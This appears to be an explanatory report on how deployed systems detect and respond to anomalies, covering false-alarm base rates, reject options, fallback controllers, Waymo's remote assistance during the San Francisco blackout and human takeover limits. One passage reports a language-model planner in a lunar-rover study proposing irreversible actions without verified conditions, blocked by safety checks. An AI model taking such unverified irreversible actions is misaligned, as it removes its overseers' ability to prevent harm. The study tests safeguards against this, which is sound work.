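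The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. If the scores of ordinary and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.9995. Common test data can also obscure the problem because they contain a larger share of anomalies. In the HDFS logs, 2.9% of sessions are anomalous, so about 75% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. DeepLog had a recall of 96% and a false alarm rate of 0.15% on HDFS. With the same recall and false alarm rate, only about 1 alarm in 160 would be correct if anomalies were as rare as 1 in 100,000.

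Catching more anomalies would hardly help, since the detector already catches 99 of the 100. Its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower, for half of its alarms to be correct. Large systems need low false alarm rates in any case. Le and Zhang cite a figure of 120 to 200 million log lines an hour for Alibaba's cloud systems. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of those lines would produce more than a million false alarms an hour.

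A second check can remove many false alarms if it makes different mistakes. Suppose another detector with the same accuracy examines each of the 100,098 alarms. If its errors are independent, it confirms 98 of the 99 anomalies but only about 1,000 of the false alarms, so about 9% of the remaining alarms are correct. A third independent check would raise this to about 91%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because two detectors will often flag the same ordinary cases, especially if both use the same features.

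### Choosing a threshold

A low share of correct alarms doesn't make a detector useless, since checking an alarm may cost little compared with missing an anomaly. If p is the probability that a case is anomalous, ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. An alarm is worthwhile when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose checking a false alarm costs $10. If missing an anomaly costs $5,000, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of an anomaly is above 1 in 501. If missing one costs $100,000, the threshold drops to 1 in 10,001.

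The table applies this to the ten million cases. The loose threshold is the one from the earlier example. The strict threshold lowers the false alarm rate to 0.01%, which also lowers the sensitivity to about 82% if the scores follow a bell curve.

| | Anomalies missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs $5,000 | Total cost if a miss costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100 | 0 | $500,000 | $10,000,000 |
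| Strict threshold | 18 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $1,810,000 |
| Loose threshold | 1 | 100,000 | $1,005,000 | $1,100,000 |

The loose threshold costs more than having no detector if a miss costs $5,000. If a miss costs $100,000, the loose threshold costs less than the strict one, even though 999 in 1,000 of its alarms are false. The cheapest threshold is then between the two, at the point where a case has a 1 in 10,001 chance of being anomalous. This threshold misses three or four anomalies, causes about 24,000 false alarms and costs about $570,000 in total.

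Engineers can seldom do this calculation precisely. Converting an anomaly score into a probability and estimating the sensitivity both require examples of anomalies as well as ordinary cases. If 1 case in 100,000 is anomalous, a company would have to examine ten million cases to find about 100 anomalies, and those would represent only the kinds that had already happened.

When the costs or sensitivity are unknown, a company can start from the number of alarms its staff can check. If they can check 50 a day and the system handles a million cases in that time, the false alarm rate has to stay below 0.005%. Xiao and colleagues report how many anomalies a given amount of checking would find. They trained a classifier on HDFS logs, gave it the unlabelled message types of BlueGene/L, and had it rank stretches of the BlueGene/L logs by how suspicious they looked. Checking the top 1% would have found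 4.4% of the anomalies, and checking the top 5% would have found 15.7%. About a tenth of the stretches were anomalous, so a perfect ranking would have found about 10% and 49%, respectively.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds. An engineer can check an extra item in a queue in a few minutes, but a car that stops on a freeway for no reason can cause a crash. A car may therefore need a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

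## What should a system do once it has detected an anomaly?

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a better action than the one the system was about to take. Suppose a driverless car detects a mattress lying across its lane. The car could ask a person to decide, which engineers call deferral. It could switch to a fallback, a simple and cautious action such as braking to a stop. It could avoid committing to an action for a few seconds while slower software identifies the object. It could also adapt, changing its settings or memory so that it treats mattresses differently from then on. The best choice depends largely on how fast the situation is changing and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

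### When declining costs less than deciding

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose an error costs 100, a review by a person costs 2 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the classifier's top answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p). Deferring always costs 2, so it is cheaper when

100 × (1 − p) > 2

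which means whenever p is below 98%. More generally, the threshold is 1 − c, where c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule in this form for any number of classes.

The system only needs to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a review costs 0.2 times as much as an error, so the threshold is 80% and the system treats probabilities of 88% and 96% the same way. With two classes, the top probability is never below 50%, so a review is never worthwhile if it costs more than half as much as an error. The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers are wrong in 3% of cases, their errors raise the cost of a review from 2 to 5, and the threshold falls to 95%.

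The rule's weak point is its reliance on p. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) likewise calls it inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data.

On familiar inputs, engineers can check the probabilities against outcomes and correct them. Suppose that after this correction, the classifier assigns a probability of 99% to each of its answers on 1,000 familiar inputs. About 10 answers will be wrong, at a cost of 1,000, while reviewing every input would cost 2,000. If the classifier also assigns 99% to its answers on 1,000 unfamiliar inputs but only half are right, the 500 errors cost 50,000. Under Chow's rule, the system should still answer, because p is still 99%.

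A separate anomaly detector can correct for a classifier's overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an input has probability u of being unfamiliar, and the classifier is always right on familiar inputs and right half the time on unfamiliar ones. Its chance of being right is then 1 − u/2. If the system should defer whenever that chance is below 98%, it should defer once u passes 4%, even if the classifier reports complete certainty. But where anomalies are so rare that only 1 alarm in 1,000 is correct, an alarm raises u to just 0.1%, and the system should still answer.

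### A sepsis model that withholds its score

In April 2020 Michigan paused its sepsis alerts for every patient. A less drastic remedy is a model that can decline to make a prediction for individual patients. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, COMPOSER, which tries to predict sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it.

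COMPOSER first condenses a patient's measurements and their timing into a shorter list of numbers. It then uses a conformal test to rank how unusual this list is compared with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the case conforms well enough, a second network calculates a risk score. If it doesn't, COMPOSER labels it "indeterminate" and gives no score. The cause may be an unusual patient, a data error or many missing measurements.

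The researchers trained and tested COMPOSER on six cohorts totalling 515,720 patients from the intensive care units and emergency departments of two US academic medical centres. COMPOSER made more than 6 million predictions. It labelled as indeterminate about 20% of those for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with sepsis. For about 1% of the sepsis patients in a typical cohort, it withheld every score in the period that mattered.

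COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour in intensive care at the second hospital, which had supplied no training data, while an ordinary neural network raised 0.296. In a unit with 20 beds, that is about one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of one every 10. Shashikumar and colleagues report 77% to 85% fewer false alarms across the comparisons and credit the indeterminate label. But COMPOSER also processes the records differently from the ordinary network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect.

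The share of alarms that were correct hardly changed, at 24.3% against 23.0%. If both measures count the same alarms, COMPOSER must also have raised far fewer correct alarms. It still raised at least one timely alarm for more than 90% of sepsis patients, so the correct alarms it no longer raised may mostly have been repeats for the same patients.

Withholding a score also differs from handing the case to a person. In the intensive care cohorts, about a quarter of the predictions for patients without sepsis were indeterminate. With hourly predictions, a 20-bed unit would have about five such cases an hour, far more than the remaining false alarms. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat these patients differently from patients with low scores. They suggest ordering more tests when data are missing, and reviewing the model if the weekly rate of indeterminate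 cases rises.

These results all come from past records, so they can't show whether the model helps patients. That depends on how clinicians respond, and the researchers planned clinical trials to find out. The test on later patients at the first hospital ended in February 2020, so it also can't show whether COMPOSER would have recognized COVID-19 as unfamiliar.

### Handing control to something simpler

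A moving machine often can't wait for a reviewer, so engineers can give it two controllers. A complex one, often learned from data, operates the machine in normal conditions. The other is simple enough that engineers can verify, by proof or thorough testing, that it keeps the machine safe. Hodge and colleagues describe switching logic that passes control from the learned controller to the safety controller. Engineers then don't have to verify the learned controller if the switch happens in time.

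Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 6 metres per second squared, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It needs

20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks the situation ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks. Braking therefore has to begin while the mattress is at least 35 metres away, and a perfect brake controller that takes over at 30 metres will still hit it. So the monitor has to test each command before the car carries it out, and reject any that would leave the simple controller unable to stop.

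*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends this test to cover completing the trip as well as avoiding collisions. Its monitor rejects commands that would leave the car unable to do both. In randomized tests with planted faults, cars with this monitor completed more trips than cars with monitors that checked only immediate safety. Each check took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

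The verification depends on assumptions. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 200 metres to stop instead of 33. Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may no longer hold outside the conditions a system was designed for. This applies to the simple controller too, so an anomaly can cause the fallback to fail as well as the system it replaces.

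### Where stopping is safe

Stopping is a popular fallback because it gives people time to respond and usually limits the damage a machine can do. A robot arm in a fenced-off cell can stop safely in almost any position. A car can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but on a freeway the traffic behind may hit it, and stopping on a railway crossing is worse than driving on. A drone can't switch off its motors in midair, so it needs somewhere to land.

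*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) asked at least 11 people to judge possible boat manoeuvres in each of 40 harbour scenes. The scenes contained a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. In 45% of the scenes, most of the judges found holding position acceptable. Holding position does not always reduce the danger, since a boat beside a fire, for example, stays just as close to it.

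Stopping can also be safe for the machine but bad for its task. Space robots have generally run procedures that engineers validated before launch, and they stop and wait for instructions when no procedure applies. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated rover at a lunar base where a power unit has failed. The spare listed in the records is faulty, and the only good modules are in units that are still running. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon for 13 days.

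Their rover keeps working after it detects an anomaly, but it checks the repairs proposed by its planner, a language model, before acting on them. It tries a reversible action unless it knows that a required condition is false, because a wrong guess only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every condition with its sensors or, where necessary, with Earth. It can therefore remove the failed module while it waits for permission to remove a working one.

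The rover completed 20 of 21 runs with faults of this kind. Conventional procedures completed none, partly because the test deliberately used faults that their writers had not covered. In 58 full simulations, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an unverified condition 19 times, and the rover blocked it every time. A version that acted unless a condition was known to be false took 8 hazardous actions in 36 runs, such as putting cargo on an occupied stand. Checking the conditions for every action was also safe but slower. The typical run took 1.5 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times when the rover checked only irreversible actions.

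The guarantee depends on accurate sensor readings. In simpler simulations with correct readings, the selective rule led to no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials. With 10% of readings wrong, it led to a hazardous action in 4 of 1,000 trials. Huang and colleagues also stopped the mission clock while waiting for the language model, which typically took 16 seconds per call and 12 minutes per run. That delay may be acceptable on the Moon, but a vehicle in traffic would have to keep moving safely in the meantime.

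### Buying time to think

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed to deal with such delays. A detector takes a few hundredths of a second to compare a description of the current scene with the robot's past experience. If the scene is unusual, the detector triggers a language model, which decides whether the robot should continue or carry out one of several recovery plans. For a delivery drone, these plans might be to land in a field or in a car park.

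The drone needs a plan while it waits for the language model's answer, because otherwise it may fly past the point from which it could still reach the field. AESOP calculates a path to each recovery site and makes all the paths identical for as long as the model might take to answer. The drone follows this shared stretch, usually descending and slowing down, and can still reach every site when the answer arrives.

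In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site the language model had chosen. A method that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of them, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. These percentages don't measure whether the site was a good choice. In a separate test on unusual scenes, GPT-4 reasoned step by step about whether the aircraft needed to react. It missed 11% of the dangerous scenes and reacted needlessly to 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 missed 18% and reacted needlessly to 28%.

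The simulation assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds and planned 4 seconds ahead. In the hardware tests, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4, the more reliable model, took 18.9, so GPT-4 would have answered long after the plan ran out. Both models are now old, but systems still have to trade careful reasoning against a quick answer.

One solution is to do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FORTRESS that does this. During normal flight, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks for possible landing sites. Another model lists general dangers such as "near human" or "high temperature". Each step takes several seconds, but FORTRESS stores the results. After an alarm, it needs about 0.01 seconds to check whether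 a place resembles a listed danger and 1.3 seconds to plan a path.

The quick check can tell a ladder from a ladder with a person on it. With data from a walking robot in a room under construction, it had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe scenes) of 90%. Slower reasoning models that judged each scene on the spot reached 64% to 87%. But when the small model that compares descriptions was replaced with two alternatives, the quick check reached only 73% and 66%. FORTRESS also depends on someone or something having listed the right kinds of danger, much as script programs did. But its categories are far broader than a script, so one entry can cover many events that nobody has foreseen in detail.

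In the study by Christensen and colleagues, after the boat's alarm, a model chooses only which of several short manoeuvres to make until a person takes over. Software first removes any path that leaves the water. The best model, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, chose an acceptable manoeuvre in 68% of scenes and took about 16 seconds. A faster setting took 7 seconds and chose acceptably in 60%. The study used only 40 scenes, so the advantage over holding position is uncertain. The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path around it, and they most often missed small cues such as the diver's flag.

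In five trials on a real boat, the whole sequence worked with a delay of about 30 seconds, although staff raised the alarm by hand. In that time, a boat moving at one knot travels about 15 metres, while a car at 72 km/h would travel 600 metres.

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model meant to run alongside a car's driving software and hand control to a fallback when it recognized a hazard. They cut the time the model needed for each check from about 25 seconds to half a second. On video clips it caught 77% of the hazards, short of the 90% target. It also raised an alarm in 84 of 180 normal stretches of video, so a car that stopped at every alarm would be barely usable. A more compressed version was slightly faster but caught only 11% of the hazards. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the monitor must not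 be a car's only layer of safety.

*SENSE-VAD* (2026) tested a small vision-language model on an even harder case, driving scenes with social anomalies. The model flagged these anomalies no better than chance on any question, and it flagged every scene as anomalous when the question was about safety.

### When reacting makes things worse

Even a fast and accurate model may not be worth consulting at every alarm. If a car can't tell whether the object ahead is a cardboard box or a plastic crate, but would drive around either, identifying the object won't change its action. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes calling the slow model only when simulations suggest that its answer would improve the driving decision.

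Too much reasoning can also introduce errors. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), a driving planner was right 73.9% of the time in 402 milliseconds when it always answered quickly, and 77.9% of the time in 520 milliseconds when it always reasoned slowly. The best version reasoned slowly only in complex scenes, and was right 80.1% of the time in 430 milliseconds. In one simple scene, slow reasoning caused the planner to identify a nonexistent risk and make an unnecessary manoeuvre.

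Interrupting a task can do similar damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict when a language-model agent would fail. Its predictions were accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the model predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, undoing actions cut an agent's success rate from 64% to 38%.

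To see how this can happen, let q be the share of tasks the agent would fail without help, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate changes by

q × r − (1 − q) × d

which is positive only if q > d / (r + d). In a pilot with simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervention would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. This agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test a warning raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed 40% of the time would lose 29 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring r and d on about 50 tasks before turning such a system on.

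A better response can raise r. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) switched a robot arm from a small control program to a larger one when a detector predicted failure. This rescued 10.1% of the attempts that the small program would have lost, compared with 5.1% when the switches came at random moments and the larger program ran for about the same share of the time. But the small program failed 646 of 700 attempts on its own, so there were few successes that switching could have turned into failures.

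### Learning while the event is still going on

Declining, stopping and thinking all leave the system unchanged, so the same event will cause the same trouble next time. A robot can instead try to learn from the event. In *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026), a robot that strays too far from its planned path records images, distances and its position. It then compares its intended movement with its actual movement and uses a vision-language model to identify the cause of the difference. If the robot slipped on ice but the model identifies a nearby bush as the cause, the robot may learn to avoid the bush and drive onto the ice again.

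Sinha and colleagues suggest that AESOP could adapt by remembering when its slow language model has judged an unusual scene harmless, so that similar scenes no longer trigger the model. A drone that has paused over a keyboard on the ground would then ignore the next one.

The memory can make one wrong judgement permanent. Suppose the language model has an independent 11% chance of missing a certain hazard at each encounter. Without the memory, the drone misses it an average of 1.1 times in ten encounters. With the memory, the first miss also stops the detector from flagging the hazard at every later encounter, and the average rises to 4.4. Because the system would raise fewer alarms, it would appear to have improved.

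Other methods change a model's parameters during use. In self-training, the system treats its own top answer as correct and adjusts the parameters to make that answer more probable. This can help after a mild change, such as a new lamp over a restaurant counter, if most of the answers are still right. But suppose a program trained to tell cats from dogs receives a photograph of an airplane and gives "dog" a probability of 60%. In a simple version of self-training, each adjustment raises the score for "dog" by 1 minus its current probability. The probability rises to 69% after one adjustment and to 91% after ten, although the program has received no new evidence. After about 50 adjustments, the probability passes the 98% threshold from Chow's rule, and the program stops asking for help.

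Engineers can prevent this by letting the system learn from a case only after a person or a later outcome has confirmed the answer. The system then has to wait for that confirmation, as hospitals did during the pandemic, and the event may be over by the time it arrives.

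## Why does recovery depend on people, and when does their help fall short?

Most ways of dealing with an anomaly eventually depend on a person. When a system defers, someone has to decide, and when a car stops, someone has to either tell it when to continue or take it away. People can do this because they know things that were not in the training data and can walk up to a stalled car and move it. But there are far fewer helpers than machines, the helpers also make mistakes, and a single event can leave hundreds of machines needing help at once.

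### How a driverless car gets advice

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote assistants answer a car's questions or suggest what it should do, without driving it. A car that reaches a construction site with oddly placed cones, for example, may send a question about which lane they close. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video. The reply may be an answer to the question, a lane to use or, in the most complicated cases, a path around an obstacle. The car's software checks the suggestion and can reject it. If the car still can't continue, Waymo sends someone to retrieve it.

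In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the use of remote assistants, Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Roughly half worked in the US, at sites in Arizona and Michigan, and half in the Philippines. Each request goes to a free assistant with the right training, rather than to someone watching that particular car, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. In most cases the car's software resolves the question before anyone answers. A specialized US team, included in the 70, handles collisions and deals with the police. Rivers reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November.

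Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way transmission delay of 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those abroad. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo's letter gave no worst case. A car travelling at 72 km/h covers 5 metres in 250 milliseconds but 200 metres in ten seconds, so assistants can't help it avoid a collision, and Waymo doesn't use them for that. For a car that has already stopped, the wait for a free assistant can matter much more than the transmission delay.

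Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies that the senator asked refused to disclose it. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen. Its other figures allow only a loose upper limit on how much help its cars get. With 400,000 trips a week and 70 assistants on duty at any time, each hour of an assistant's work supports about 34 trips. That is too many for one person to steer, but it leaves time for five 20-second exchanges per trip.

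### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, however, the car sent a request to a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the reply.

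According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

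Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's count of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks and two by police or firefighters, about 4% of the stops.

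KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they seem to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. Some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, so the total overstates the trouble at dark signals. But it doesn't measure how long the cars blocked traffic, which Waymo's representatives declined to disclose at a city hearing in March.

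The city's records give more detail on the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Stalled Waymos blocked city transit vehicles seven times, delaying one by 41 minutes.

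Emergency dispatchers were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which together took more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and the dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo so that other crews could get in. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the roads.

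Waymo has since changed the cars and the way it monitors requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation. An internal alert goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly rise. The company also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and started sorting problems by urgency. It would not say how many people it had added. A state law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

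Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" and stressed its scale. The confirmation requests were a precaution from the early days of the service, and they had worked in smaller outages. Cyprus Mail quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, as calling the event "a shot across the bow". He thinks a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove that it can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator, argues that remote staff exist to handle situations that the cars can't. She wants federal rules that require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both want extra permit requirements for large fleets.

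The evidence favours the critics, who say Waymo could have foreseen the problem. The company had already programmed its cars for dark signals, and they usually crossed them successfully, so a dark signal was at most a rare event. The scale was new, with hundreds of cars meeting dark signals on the same evening. Waymo could have calculated the effect in advance from the size of its fleet and the number of its assistants.

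### Why the queue grew

Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. Suppose also that on an ordinary day, 3,000 cars each send a request every half hour on average, for a total of 100 a minute. If the cars send requests independently, the number of requests in a minute has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. It exceeds 140 in only about one minute in 16,000, so 70 assistants seem to be more than enough.

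Now a power cut raises the rate to 300 a minute. The queue grows by 300 − 140 = 160 a minute, so 1,600 requests are waiting after ten minutes. A new request then has to wait

1,600 / 140 ≈ 11.4 minutes

for an answer. Even if the rate drops straight back to 100 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and need another 40 minutes to clear it.

If the requests were independent, 300 in a minute would be 20 standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen. They aren't independent during a blackout, because the same power cut causes all of them. Records from ordinary days therefore can't show how many assistants such an event requires.

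To keep up with 300 requests a minute, the company would need 150 assistants, and most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on other days. It could instead cut the time per request to 14 seconds, but that would make mistakes more likely. Reducing the number of requests is more promising, because requests with the same cause often have the same answer. One person can confirm that the power is out and pass this on to every car in the area, as Waymo's new system does. This works less well if the cars need help for different reasons, as they might after an earthquake that damaged only some streets.

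A real queue could be worse than the one in the example because waiting cars block other cars, which may then need help too. If every ten waiting cars caused one more request a minute, a queue of 1,600 would add 160 requests a minute, more than the assistants can answer. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the blackout. He speculates that companies manage requests poorly once there are too many, and that treating each car as independent makes it hard to free them in the right order. The order also matters in emergencies, because if assistants take the oldest request first, a car in front of an ambulance gets no priority over one on an empty side street.

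The queue also makes the usual rule for when to defer to a person less reliable. The rule is based on a fixed burden for each review, but in a blackout every request lengthens the wait for the next one.

A long queue would do less harm if the cars waited somewhere safe. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the company's driverless trucks have to stay safe if no assistant replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can put fewer cars on the road. Smith argues that a car should not count as Level 4, the category for cars that need no person to take over, if it just pauses in a traffic lane when a human driver would not. Koopman similarly argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo drops to a lower level for tens of seconds whenever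 it asks for help.

### When the helper is wrong

Fast answers can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus.

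In his report, Markey uses this case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. He also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated video. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold local licences, but this one worked in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff doesn't explain the error. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published these findings.

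A car can refuse advice, but it is least able to check that advice when it most needs help. If an assistant proposes a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the software can make the car wait. Waymo has published a video of such a case. But the car in Austin requested help because its software could not determine whether the signals were active, so it had no confident reading to check the answer against.

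Here the car had already done the right thing, and the help made the outcome worse. If a car stops correctly at 1,000 school buses and asks about each one, assistants who are right 99.5% of the time will send it past five of them. A second opinion on each request would reduce this number but double the work. Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time. Those who make a mistake lose their certification until they have had more training.

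### Work for police and firefighters

Some cars need help from someone on the spot, and police officers and firefighters are often the nearest people. San Francisco documented at least four incidents during the blackout in which first responders moved stalled cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city thinks its own count is too low because crews had more urgent work than filing reports. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, as saying that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that emergency services had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it doesn't want this to become the default.

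On 1 March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to take another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. Minutes later, firefighters found four or five more Waymos backed up at an intersection on a corridor they had set up for ambulances. According to The Austin Chronicle, police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars through. The cars moved only after someone contacted remote assistance.

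During a fire near Redwood City, California, the highway police told drivers to leave the freeway by driving the wrong way along it. A Waymo robotaxi could not do this, even with help from remote staff, so Waymo called 911 and asked officers to drive the car away. Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine* describes the incident and cites TechCrunch's count of at least six cases in which police or firefighters had to do the driving. Officers can't drive a robotaxi built without a steering wheel, so it would need a tow truck.

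Passengers cause extra work as well. A taxi driver can shake a sleeping customer awake, but a remote assistant can only talk through the loudspeakers and, if nobody stirs, call 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. About 3% of the calls ended with a trip to hospital. Calling was a reasonable precaution, but most of the calls were false alarms, and the ambulance service paid for them. Companies do pay for some similar work, such as hiring nearby gig workers to close doors that passengers have left open.

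### The hardest cases and the least practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why human help is likely to be weakest when it is needed most. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watch an automatic system and take over if it fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be harder. Because the system does the routine work, the operator gets little practice. After years of monitoring, even an experienced operator may have lost the skills needed to take over when something goes wrong.

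Bainbridge also pointed out that people who control a process know its state, whereas someone who takes over has to find it out first. They can't rely on having watched closely, because people struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year gets 180 chances to practise if the system needs help once every 10 hours, but only about two if engineers improve it until it needs help once every 1,000 hours.

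Researchers have tested part of this argument in driving simulators. The software drives until it sounds a request to take over, and the researchers measure how long the driver takes to do so. In *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave 32 people this request either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) removed the urgency and let 26 drivers resume control when they felt ready. The fastest took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading.

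Drivers can also take the wheel sooner than they can drive well again. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. A car at 110 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time.

These results support Bainbridge's point that people taking over have to rebuild their understanding of the situation. Her point about practice also has some support. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues reviewed 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019) and found that people took over faster if they had done so earlier in the same experiment. But simulator sessions last minutes or hours, so they can't show whether skills decline over years. Participants also know that something is likely to happen, which probably makes them more alert than a commuter on a familiar road.

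Doctors who regularly use AI may become less skilled at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI on 1,443 patients at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within a few months. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall.

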